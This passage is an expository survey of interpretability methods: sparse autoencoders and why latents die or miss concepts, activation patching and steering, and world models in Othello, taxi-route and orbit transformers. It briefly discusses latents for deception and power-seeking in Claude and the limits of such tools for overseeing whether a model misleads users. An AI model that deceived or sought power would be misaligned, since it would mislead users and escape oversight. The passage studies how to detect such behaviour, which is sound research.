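Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their penalty multiplies each *zᵢ* by the length of *dᵢ*, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every *zᵢ* and lengthening every *dᵢ*, without making anything sparser. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and each had fewer than 300 active on an average token. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder's training data was all text.

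Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty because it also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. Their TopK design keeps the *k* largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the main loss is the reconstruction error. They used it to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

### Why latents die

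Many latents are never active. Both teams call a latent dead if it is not active over 10 million tokens. On Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, where about 12 million of the 34 million latents were still active. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent this.

A silent latent tends to stay silent because its gradient is zero. When *wᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ* is well below zero, ReLU outputs zero, and a small change to the latent's weights changes neither that output nor the reconstruction. Training therefore leaves those weights where they are, and the latent can recover only if something else changes, such as the shared vector *b*.

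On some models, most of a sparse autoencoder's latents are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou used identical settings on many models in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. On ESM3, another protein model, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

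They traced this to a few activation values that are large and nearly the same for every input. Suppose one value is always about 1,000, the others vary by about 1, and *b* starts at zero. A latent whose random starting weight on the large value is −0.01 gets −10 from it. The other values vary too little to offset that, so the latent is never active. A latent with a weight of +0.01 gets +10 and is active on every input.

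Simon and colleagues measure the problem with *γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖*, where *μ* is the average activation and *σ* lists how much each value varies. If the varying part is roughly normal, the share of latents that ReLU keeps silent on all of 100,000 test activations is *Φ(−4.26/γ)*, where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution:

| *γ* | Latents dead at the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 15 | 39% |
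| very large | 50% |

In a TopK autoencoder, a latent can also die by never ranking among the *k* largest. With 8,192 latents and *k* = 64, up to 99.2% can be dead at the start of training. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genome models, the rank correlation between *γ* and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents that ReLU always set to zero and 0.89 for latents that never ranked among the *k* largest.

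Latents also die when the directions they should learn resemble one another. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, combining 16 at a time. Every design they tried worked reasonably well when the directions were unrelated. When the directions shared a large common component, TopK autoencoders lost over 95% of their latents, although the features were all still in the data. Their new design lost about 41%. They used none of the usual methods for reviving latents, so these losses are probably higher than in normal practice.

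#### Reviving them

One method periodically resets dead latents to point towards activations the dictionary reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues instead initialize each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its dictionary entry, and add a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead.

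The second loss also passes through ReLU, so it gives no gradient to a latent that is below zero on every input. Simon and colleagues found that such latents recover only as *b* slowly approaches the average activation. With artificial data and *γ* of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps.

A simpler fix is to set *b* to the average activation at the start of training. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with the extra loss, and almost none with this change. Evo1, a genome model, was an exception because 4 of its 4,096 directions held 99% of the variation, so TopK could select few latents. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally removed the dead latents there too.

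#### What a dead latent is evidence of

The ESM3 experiment also shows how many concepts a badly trained dictionary can miss. Simon and colleagues checked 187 known biological concepts and counted one as found if some latent matched it with an F1 score above 0.7. The F1 score combines the share of a concept's cases that the latent detects with the share of its detections that are correct. With 8,192 latents, the ordinary dictionary found 73 concepts. The dictionary that started from the average activation found 127, and even a version a quarter the size found 100.

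The model was the same each time, and subtracting a constant vector cannot add information, so at least 54 concepts were readable from ESM3's activations but missing from the first dictionary. A high share of dead latents is evidence that the autoencoder's training was poorly suited to the activations, but it is not evidence of how much the model has learned.

Researchers also can't link a dead latent to any particular gap, because they identify a latent's concept from the inputs that activate it, and a dead latent has none. Some latents counted as dead may still work. The usual definition counts a latent as dead if it doesn't activate in a sample of 10 million tokens, but a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of activating in a sample that size.

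### Boroughs without a latent

The latents that do activate also miss some of what a model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary and found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt naming it and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then wrote a description of each latent from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specifically about the concept.

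This search could have overlooked a latent that ranked sixth or had a poor description. The model might also represent some boroughs more clearly in a layer that the autoencoder was not applied to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists four possible reasons for a failed search besides the model itself: the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data and the encoder.

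If dictionaries typically had latents for 60% of the concepts a model represents, a missing latent would be weak evidence of a blind spot. If a model represented 90 out of a list of 100 concepts, its dictionary would have latents for 54 of them. Of the 46 concepts without a latent, the model would represent 36 and lack only 10.

#### The frequency threshold

Whether a concept gets its own latent depends heavily on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency in the training text was a little below one divided by the number of living latents.

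With 12 million living latents, the threshold is therefore around one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 80 times too rare, and would need a dictionary with about a billion living latents. If 65% of latents died, as in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary would need nearly 2.9 billion latents in total. The autoencoder would also need more training text, because each concept has to appear enough times for it to learn. Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, in which such a concept appears only about 40 times.

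Larger dictionaries for the same model include concepts that smaller ones lack. In a comparison of three dictionaries, the two larger ones had a group of latents for earthquakes near a latent for San Francisco, while the smallest had none in that region. The San Francisco latent also split into two latents in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. So only some of the extra latents represent missing concepts, and many divide concepts that the dictionary already covered.

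A missing latent is also harder to interpret when the concept is rare. The autoencoders' training text was very similar to the model's, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell which mattered more. A model may well represent rare concepts poorly, for the reasons toy models of superposition suggest, so a missing latent for an obscure element could reflect a weakness in the model, the dictionary or both.

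#### Encoded without a latent of its own

Templeton and colleagues point out that a concept with no latent of its own may still be present in the reconstructed activations. In their example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York state could together specify New York City. A search for a single New York City latent would fail even though the dictionary had captured the concept.

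Other concepts may be in the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, which omit this unexplained part, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

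### A test with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can calculate what share of them a dictionary has found. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses artificial activations made from known features. The features are 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation is the sum of about 20 of them. Some features are up to 20,000 times more common than others, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real models.

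They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, so it had the right size and sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, an angle of less than about 37 degrees. They compared TopK with BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

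All four sparse autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the 3,200 features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. All 3,200 features were in the data, so inferring that a feature was absent because it had no latent would have been wrong every time.

The recovered features were almost all among the most common. In this test, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct a large part of the data while missing most of the features. Autoencoders can also miss features that aren't rare. In a second version of the test, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. The directions BatchTopK found worked well for reconstruction but had little to do with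 the ones that generated the data.

The exact percentages probably don't carry over to language models, because Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent, whereas real features are often related. Small changes in settings can also have large effects. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another artificial test with 128 features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when *k* was 20 but only 23.4% when *k* was 50.

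#### When the dictionary is right and the latent is still silent

A latent can be silent even when its concept is present and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The paper uses a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity penalty or bias terms and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, and it shows that the true directions are an optimal dictionary for this autoencoder. If the three features have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the latents are silent although their features are present.

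No method could tell from this activation whether the third feature was present, so missing it is not a fault of the autoencoder. The three directions cancel when added in equal amounts, so the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would give the same activation. But every combination of nonnegative values that fits this activation includes at least 0.2 of the second feature, yet its latent does not activate. Cui and colleagues prove that the simplified autoencoder recovers everything only when features are extremely sparse, so that two are almost never present together.

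#### Random dictionaries score well too

For real models, researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations, whether people or language models can describe its latents, and whether editing latents changes the output as expected. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a dictionary must learn the right directions to score well on these measures. They trained three versions of an autoencoder on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. In the first, the dictionary directions stayed random. In the second, they had to stay close to random directions, and in the third, the encoder weights stayed random.

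The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on how well descriptions predicted a latent's activity, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying concepts from single latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will match a given concept by chance. High scores on these tests therefore do not show that a dictionary contains the model's own features, let alone all of them.

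These results have limits. The closest matches mostly came from the mildest restriction, which let each direction move by up to about 37 degrees. With fixed directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Shi and colleagues note that the rest of the autoencoder was still trained in every version. They also note that in two other layers, one in Gemma and one in a Llama model, random and ordinary dictionaries both scored near 0.5 on editing, so the test didn't distinguish them. On a stricter test, which used edits to control how GPT-2 chose between two names, random dictionaries did much worse than trained ones.

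### Silence when the concept is present

If a researcher can label a concept, a probe can test whether the model encodes it even when no latent matches it. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study of a transformer that learned chess from lists of moves. Linear probes recovered the board's properties with a score of 0.98, while the best dictionaries scored 0.48 when a single latent had to match each property. When several latents could stand for the same property, the dictionaries scored 0.85 at rebuilding the board. This supports the point that a model can encode a concept that has no latent of its own.

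The probes did less well on 6 of 15 concepts from chess strategy, and the dictionaries did worst on the same 6. A missing latent for one of these concepts may therefore partly reflect a weak encoding in the model.

#### Specific latents that replace general ones

The penalty on activity can keep a latent inactive even when its concept is present. Suppose a model has one direction for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". If the autoencoder has a latent for each direction, "sun" activates the S latent and "short" activates both. If each activates with a strength of 1, the total activity for "short" is 2.

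Now suppose the second latent's dictionary entry is the sum of both directions. Only that latent then has to be active on "short", so the total activity drops to 1 with the same reconstruction. (If the penalty also counts the length of the entry, the total is about 1.41, which is still less than 2.) Training can therefore favour a dictionary in which the S latent is inactive on "short", an effect researchers call absorption.

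Shi and colleagues report a case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words that begin with S fairly well but did not activate on "short"; a latent specific to that word activated instead. Switching off the specific latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. Across many dictionaries tested on first letters, absorption affected up to about 35% of cases on average and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

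A person who looked only at the words that activated the S latent would see correct examples and have no reason to suspect that it missed some words beginning with S. Finding those gaps also requires starting with words that begin with S and checking which latents they activate.

#### Concepts on curves

Some concepts do not lie along a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for temperatures, ages and colours lie on other curved shapes. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the shapes affect its behaviour.

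A dictionary could capture a loop with a few latents whose directions span the loop's plane. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix this solution with another, in which many overlapping latents each respond to one stretch of the curve. To represent years, most of the dictionaries they tested used some latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits. Someone looking for a "year" latent might find none, although the activations encode the year in detail. Bhalla and colleagues recovered such shapes by grouping latents according to how often they are active together or exclude one another.

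The design of the autoencoder also limits what one latent can pick out. With ReLU, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a single latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary can separate all of the concept's examples from everything else. Suppose a model stored temperature as a position on a straight line, with mild between cold and hot. A latent could respond to hot alone, or to mild and hot together, but never to mild alone. Two latents, one active for everything warmer than cold and the other for everything cooler than hot, would be active together only for mild temperatures, but neither would look like a latent for "mild".

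TopK does not have the same limit, because a latent's activity also depends on its competitors. However, it uses the same number of latents for every input. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that it therefore struggles when some concepts need more dimensions than others. In the paper's experiments, autoencoders missed concepts that did not fit their design, and changing the design revealed some of them. Failing to find a concept with one type of autoencoder is therefore weaker evidence that it is absent than failing with several types that make different assumptions.

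#### Latents for what is missing

The sparsity penalty can lead sparse autoencoders to learn latents that respond to the absence of a concept, like the units that Hesse and colleagues found in image classifiers. Suppose 95% of a set of photographs contain a cat, and a cat adds a direction *u* to the activation. One dictionary sets the bias *b* to zero and has a "cat" latent with direction *u*, which is active on 95% of the photographs. Another sets *b* to *u* and has a "no cat" latent with direction *−u*, which is active on 5%. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the average penalty is 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so training should favour the second.

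In that dictionary, a silent latent means that there *is* a cat. Researchers could easily misread the latent, because the photographs that activate it most have nothing in common except the lack of a cat. Its description might be "street scenes" or blank, and a search of the descriptions for "cat" would miss it.

A latent can therefore be inactive because the concept is missing from the input, because the concept is present and the latent responds to its absence, or because another latent is active in its place. If the concept is a cat, adding one to some photographs and removing it from others would separate the first two cases, since a latent that responds to absence would become more active when the cat is removed. If no latent in the dictionary changes, the next step is to train a probe on the original activations, because the cat may be represented in the part of them that the dictionary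 does not reconstruct.

### Finding concepts nobody had named

The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when researchers don't yet know what to look for. Templeton and colleagues found latents that responded to security flaws in code, flattery, deception and attempts to gain power, without first labelling examples. Turning up some of these latents changed Claude's answers in the expected way. The researchers picked these cases by hand. They also caution that a latent for deception does not show that a model deceives anyone, since a model can represent lies without telling them.

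Such a discovery does not require a complete dictionary. If a latent responds reliably to flattery and changing it alters the model's answers, it is useful even if thousands of other concepts have no latent. Korznikov and colleagues likewise criticize how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not the method itself.

When a concept already has a name, simpler tools usually detect it better than latents do. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison on 500 concepts in two Gemma models, in which five methods that learned from small sets of labelled examples all outperformed latents. Another study tested conditions that might have favoured latents, with few labels, wrong labels or unbalanced data, but ordinary linear probes were still better on average in each. These comparisons cannot measure the value of finding a concept that nobody had thought to label. Once researchers find one through a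 latent, they can collect labelled examples of it and train a probe.

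## Editing a model's internal state to test for a mistaken representation

Reading a model's activations does not show whether the model uses what they contain, so to find a misrepresentation, researchers also have to change the state and see what happens to the answer. For a red traffic light that a model calls green, the full test has three steps:

1. Read the colour from the activations, and check that the reading is right on most other photographs.
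2. Read the colour on the photograph that the model got wrong. The reading should be "green".
3. Set the state to "red", leave everything else alone, and let the later layers finish. The answer should change to "red".

If no reader can recover the colour on other photographs, the model may have a blind spot, or the readers may be too weak. If the reading on the problem photograph is "red", the error occurs later in the model, and the colour may be encoded but unused. If the reading is "green" but editing that state doesn't change the answer, the answer doesn't depend on it.

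Harding's test for misrepresentation is essentially the third step. But an edit can correct the answer even when the state was already right. Strengthening a correct but neglected "red" signal might correct the answer, much as extra attention to the object corrected some errors in Veikherman and colleagues' study. So a corrected answer is evidence of misrepresentation only if the reading of the state was wrong before the edit.

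### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher runs the model on a photograph of a red light that it identifies correctly and saves the activations at one place, such as the lamp's visual tokens in layer 20. The researcher then runs the model on the photograph it gets wrong, replaces the activations at the same place with the saved ones, and lets the remaining layers compute an answer. If the answer changes to "red", something in the copied activations caused the change. Repeating this for many layers and tokens shows where the relevant information is.

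The copied activations also encode the weather, the background and the size of the lamp, so patching alone may not identify which property mattered. Patching works best with two photographs that differ only in the colour of the light.

Steering changes a single direction. The researcher averages the activations for many red lights and for many green ones, and takes the difference between the averages. Call this direction *u*, scaled to length 1. Suppose the component *u·h* averages 3 for red lights and −3 for green ones, and is −2 on the problem photograph. The edit

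*h′ = h + 5u*

moves the component to 3 and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two unrelated properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. Steering along the direction for the easy property could flip the network's answer about it on every test input without changing any answer about the hard one. Steering along the direction for the hard property worked equally well, unless the edit was extremely large.

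### False boards in Othello

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 grid, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, yet the next move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

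Linear probes misread more than 20% of the squares, but probes with a hidden layer misread as few as 1.7%. To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They adjusted the activations step by step until the probe read the altered board:

*h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h*

Here *L* is the probe's loss when the altered board counts as correct, and *α* is the step size. They repeated the edit in five successive layers, because later layers otherwise brought back information about the original board. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

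*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Whether a disc is black depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, which is the exclusive-or pattern that a linear probe cannot read. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, linear probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for "black" and "white". Simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's internal state then worked as well as the earlier edits, with 0.10 errors per position. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later work found linearly encoded board states even in a network with one layer and one attention head.

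Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer of the network than the complete board does. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions, so the network probably combines the board state with other methods.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the edits as confirmation that the board state has a causal role. That seems right, but the edits don't show that any of the network's own errors are misrepresentations. The researchers replaced a true board with a false one, and the network made the mistakes one would expect from the false board. Without edits, the network makes so few mistakes that there are few others to test.

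*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested board-game models on move sequences designed to provoke illegal moves. The board recovered by a probe was more accurate than the models' moves, and the direction in the internal state that would change the probe's reading was almost at right angles to the one that would change the move. These errors look more like failures to use correct information about the board than the result of a wrong representation. However, the probe read the state just before the output, when a model may have already finished using the board.

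### A familiar name with few facts behind it

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found an error in Claude 3.5 Haiku that comes closer to passing the test. They used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to trace what determines whether the model answers a question. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress it. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers increased the activation of the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

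The same signal seems to misfire on Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. When asked to name one of his papers, the model gave a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features, and with enough suppression the model declined to answer.

If the signal means "the model can answer this", it had the wrong value for Karpathy, and correcting it stopped the model from making up an answer. But the edit did not get the model to name a real Karpathy paper. The error therefore has two causes. The false signal led the model to answer, and the answer was wrong because the model lacked the fact or could not access it.

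The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, too few to establish how reliable the signal normally is. The edits also had to be large compared with the features' usual activity. Turning on the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

### A taxi with a good map and the wrong position

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SW". A model trained on random walks nearly always produced a legal next move, and a probe recovered the taxi's current intersection 99% of the time. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the model's routes had streets running in impossible directions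 and flyovers across other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

The model was also inconsistent. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, but in about half of cases the model failed to treat them alike. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

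The model could produce these routes because its internal map is wrong, which would be a large-scale misrepresentation, or because it has a correct map but failed to track the taxi's position. To find out which, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged activations in the random-walk model to compute a direction for each intersection, then used these directions to identify the taxi's position. For 99.6% of intersections, the identification was correct at least 90% of the time.

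They then "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, *X* and *T*, that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. While the taxi was at *X*, they edited its position:

*h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X*

After the edit, the model chose the move that was right for *T* in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections. To test the streets, the researchers inserted one intersection's direction, gave the model a legal move, and checked which other intersection's direction grew most. The correct neighbour's direction grew most for 77% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93%.

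So the map is largely right, and the fault lies mainly in how the model tracks its position. The model packs 4,516 intersection directions into a space where 244 dimensions hold 90% of their variation, so many directions overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that training almost never included, the signal for the true intersection weakens and others interfere. Beckmann and colleagues sorted most of the illegal moves into four groups and measured how far the probability of an illegal move fell when they cleared the interference:

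| Share of illegal moves | Position signal | Fall in illegal-move probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | A wrong intersection with a fairly similar direction is strongest | 80% |
| 24% | The true intersection is strongest, but wrong ones still affect the move | 90% |
| 29% | The true signal has nearly collapsed, and an unrelated intersection is strongest | 63% |
| 16% | A feature that promotes stopping is active, and interference is high | 74% |

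The cases in the top row are the clearest misrepresentations of the four. The model normally represents its position well, but here the reading is wrong, and removing only the wrong intersection's signal cut the probability of an illegal move by 55%. When the true intersection's signal is still the strongest, the weaker signals cause an error that a researcher would miss by checking only the top reading. When the true signal has collapsed, the model has temporarily almost lost its representation of where it is, and removing the wrong intersection's signal helps less (34%) than restoring the right one (75%).

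Beckmann and colleagues also reinforced the true position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the consistency test rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The consistency score is still far from perfect, so a weak position signal may not be the whole explanation.

The models that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest paths seem to have a different fault. In one of them, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and probes recovered only 24% of the street connections, so its map looks mostly missing. The model's behaviour fits this explanation. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%.

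But their own probe had recovered the current intersection in 91% of cases for the same model. The results may disagree because busy intersections dominate an average over cases, whereas Beckmann and colleagues counted every intersection once. The model may represent the main avenues well but barely represent the side streets.

### Orbits without a force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of simulated planets, which it did accurately even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, using a small set of examples that should be enough for a model that already computes forces. The forces it output were inaccurate, and the formulas that best fitted them were nonsensical laws of gravity that changed with the sample of data.

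The model seems to have lacked a law of gravity rather than had a wrong one. The strange formulas describe what it learned to output during the extra training, not what it had used to predict orbits. If its predictions had depended on a nonsensical force, they would hardly have been accurate.

A model can predict orbits accurately without computing a force, by fitting a curve to past positions and continuing it. Johannes Kepler similarly described orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with gravity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained new models on simple orbits and found evidence of this. They measured linear probes by *R²*, the share of a quantity's variation that a probe explains. In a model that could use 100 past positions, the probes recovered the ellipse's shape almost perfectly (*R²* of about 0.998) but the force less well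 (about 0.9). In a model limited to two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse's shape less well (about 0.9).

The equation of motion explains the difference. For a short time step *Δt*, the next position is roughly

*r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + a(t)Δt²*

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. A model with only two positions has everything except *a*, so computing *a* is the natural way to finish the prediction. A model with 100 positions can do without it.

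Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they did not establish that even the two-position model uses the force. In their simulations, the force depends only on the planet's position, which the model receives as input, so a probe may find the force even if the model does not use it to predict the path. Editing the model's internal value for the force could settle this. If the model uses the force, doubling that value should bend the predicted path by the amount the equation gives.

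Nobody can reliably read the force from the 2025 model's internal state, so the test can't get past its first step. Liu and colleagues suggest that one cause is a lack of accurate distances, without which the model could hardly compute gravity. The original software had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 separate tokens with unrelated starting embeddings, and training only partly recovered their order (*R²* of about 0.86).

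### The frog and the pellet

A frog flicks its tongue at flies, but also at small dark pellets that an experimenter throws past it. Philosophers have long disputed whether the frog's visual signal misrepresents the pellet as a fly or correctly represents a small, dark, moving thing. In the second case, the signal is accurate and the frog's only mistake is trying to eat the pellet. The same dispute affects the three-step test, because nobody can call a reading wrong without deciding what the state represents.

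One answer is that the signal's biological function determines what it represents, so it represents whatever evolution selected it to detect. Frogs with this signal survived because it led them to food, so the signal is false when a pellet triggers it. Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't settle whether the signal represents flies or small, dark, moving things, because nearly every such thing in the ancestral pond was a fly, and a frog that caught one caught the other. Karen Neander accepts that function determines what the signal represents, but argues that this detector's function is to respond to small, dark, moving things.

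Ruth Millikan looks instead at the consumer, the part of the animal that uses the signal. Snapping and swallowing nourish the frog only if there is food in front of it, so the signal means food.

Training is a network's counterpart to evolution, and a state's function is whatever made it useful for reducing the loss. Claude's "known" signal presumably survived training because it let the model answer when it had the facts and decline when it did not. If so, the signal represents "the model can answer this", and it was false for Karpathy. But if its function is only to detect familiar names, it was true, since the model does recognise him. In that case, the mistake is in the later layers, which use the familiarity of a name to trigger an answer, and the repair should be made there.

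Fodor's objection also applies here, because familiar names in training are mostly the same names that have many known facts. Researchers can test the model on names that are common in the training data but have few facts attached to them. This test would show what the signal responds to, but not what it is supposed to respond to.

On the consumer answer, a single state in the taxi model can be true for one consumer and false for another. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions in the model's internal state, and that the model often confuses these intersections without making an illegal move. The part of the model that picks out legal moves needs only information about which moves are possible, so the confused state is still true for that part. Other parts use the taxi's position to work out the direction of the destination,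 and the state may be false for them. This makes the consumer answer more practical for diagnosis, because researchers can check separately how an edit affects the legality of the moves and their direction.

### Why searches find simple features first

All these edits required finding a direction in the activations to change, and some directions are much easier to find than others. The small network with an easy and a hard property answered perfectly about both on new inputs. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the activations just before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

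The 2024 experiments identify two reasons. First, networks usually learn easy properties earlier, and those come to dominate. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, there are several ways to compute whether a sum is odd, so the signal spreads over more dimensions. A property present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. There are exceptions, such as a type of image classifier that represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

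Any method that looks for large variations will favour the easy property. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two, the network still got the easy property right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four. Sparse autoencoders have a similar bias because they train on squared error, and leaving out a feature with 5% of the variance adds about a tenth as much error as leaving out one with 50%. The lower-variance feature is no less important to the answers, and a smaller edit can flip it. If each property lay along one direction and had two equally common values, the two values of a property with a tenth of the variance would be about a third as far apart.

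Labels largely solve the problem of faintness, because anyone who sorts the inputs by whether the four-number sum is odd can find the direction by comparing the two groups' averages. But a researcher who has never thought of that sum has no reason to sort the inputs that way. Edits therefore cannot reveal a feature that the search missed, though they can confirm that a known one matters. This seriously limits oversight, since a property such as "this answer would mislead the user" is probably complex and rare in training.

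A successful edit can even discourage researchers from looking for other causes. Lampinen and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that a strong edit may overwhelm those causes, making the edited feature appear to be the only one that matters. The Othello network may be an example, since editing its internal board works late in the game even though the network seems to have another way to find legal moves by then. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the model's behaviour as completely as possible. If the known features can't explain some of its answers, researchers have a reason to keep looking.

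### Edits that create their own effect

An edit can also change the answer through a route the model never normally uses. Suppose a layer has two numbers, *h = (h₁, h₂)*. On ordinary photographs, *h₁* is either 1, which represents a red light, or −1, which represents a green one, and *h₂* is always 0. The later layers don't use *h₁* and get the colour from somewhere else, but they would output "red" whenever *h₂* was above 0.5.

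A probe that adds the two numbers reads the colour well, because *h₂* contributes nothing. When a red light has the sun behind it, *h* is (−1, 0), and both the model's answer and the probe's reading are "green". Adding the probe's direction, (1, 1), to *h* gives (0, 1), which changes both to "red". The state has passed all three steps, although *h₁* has never affected an answer.

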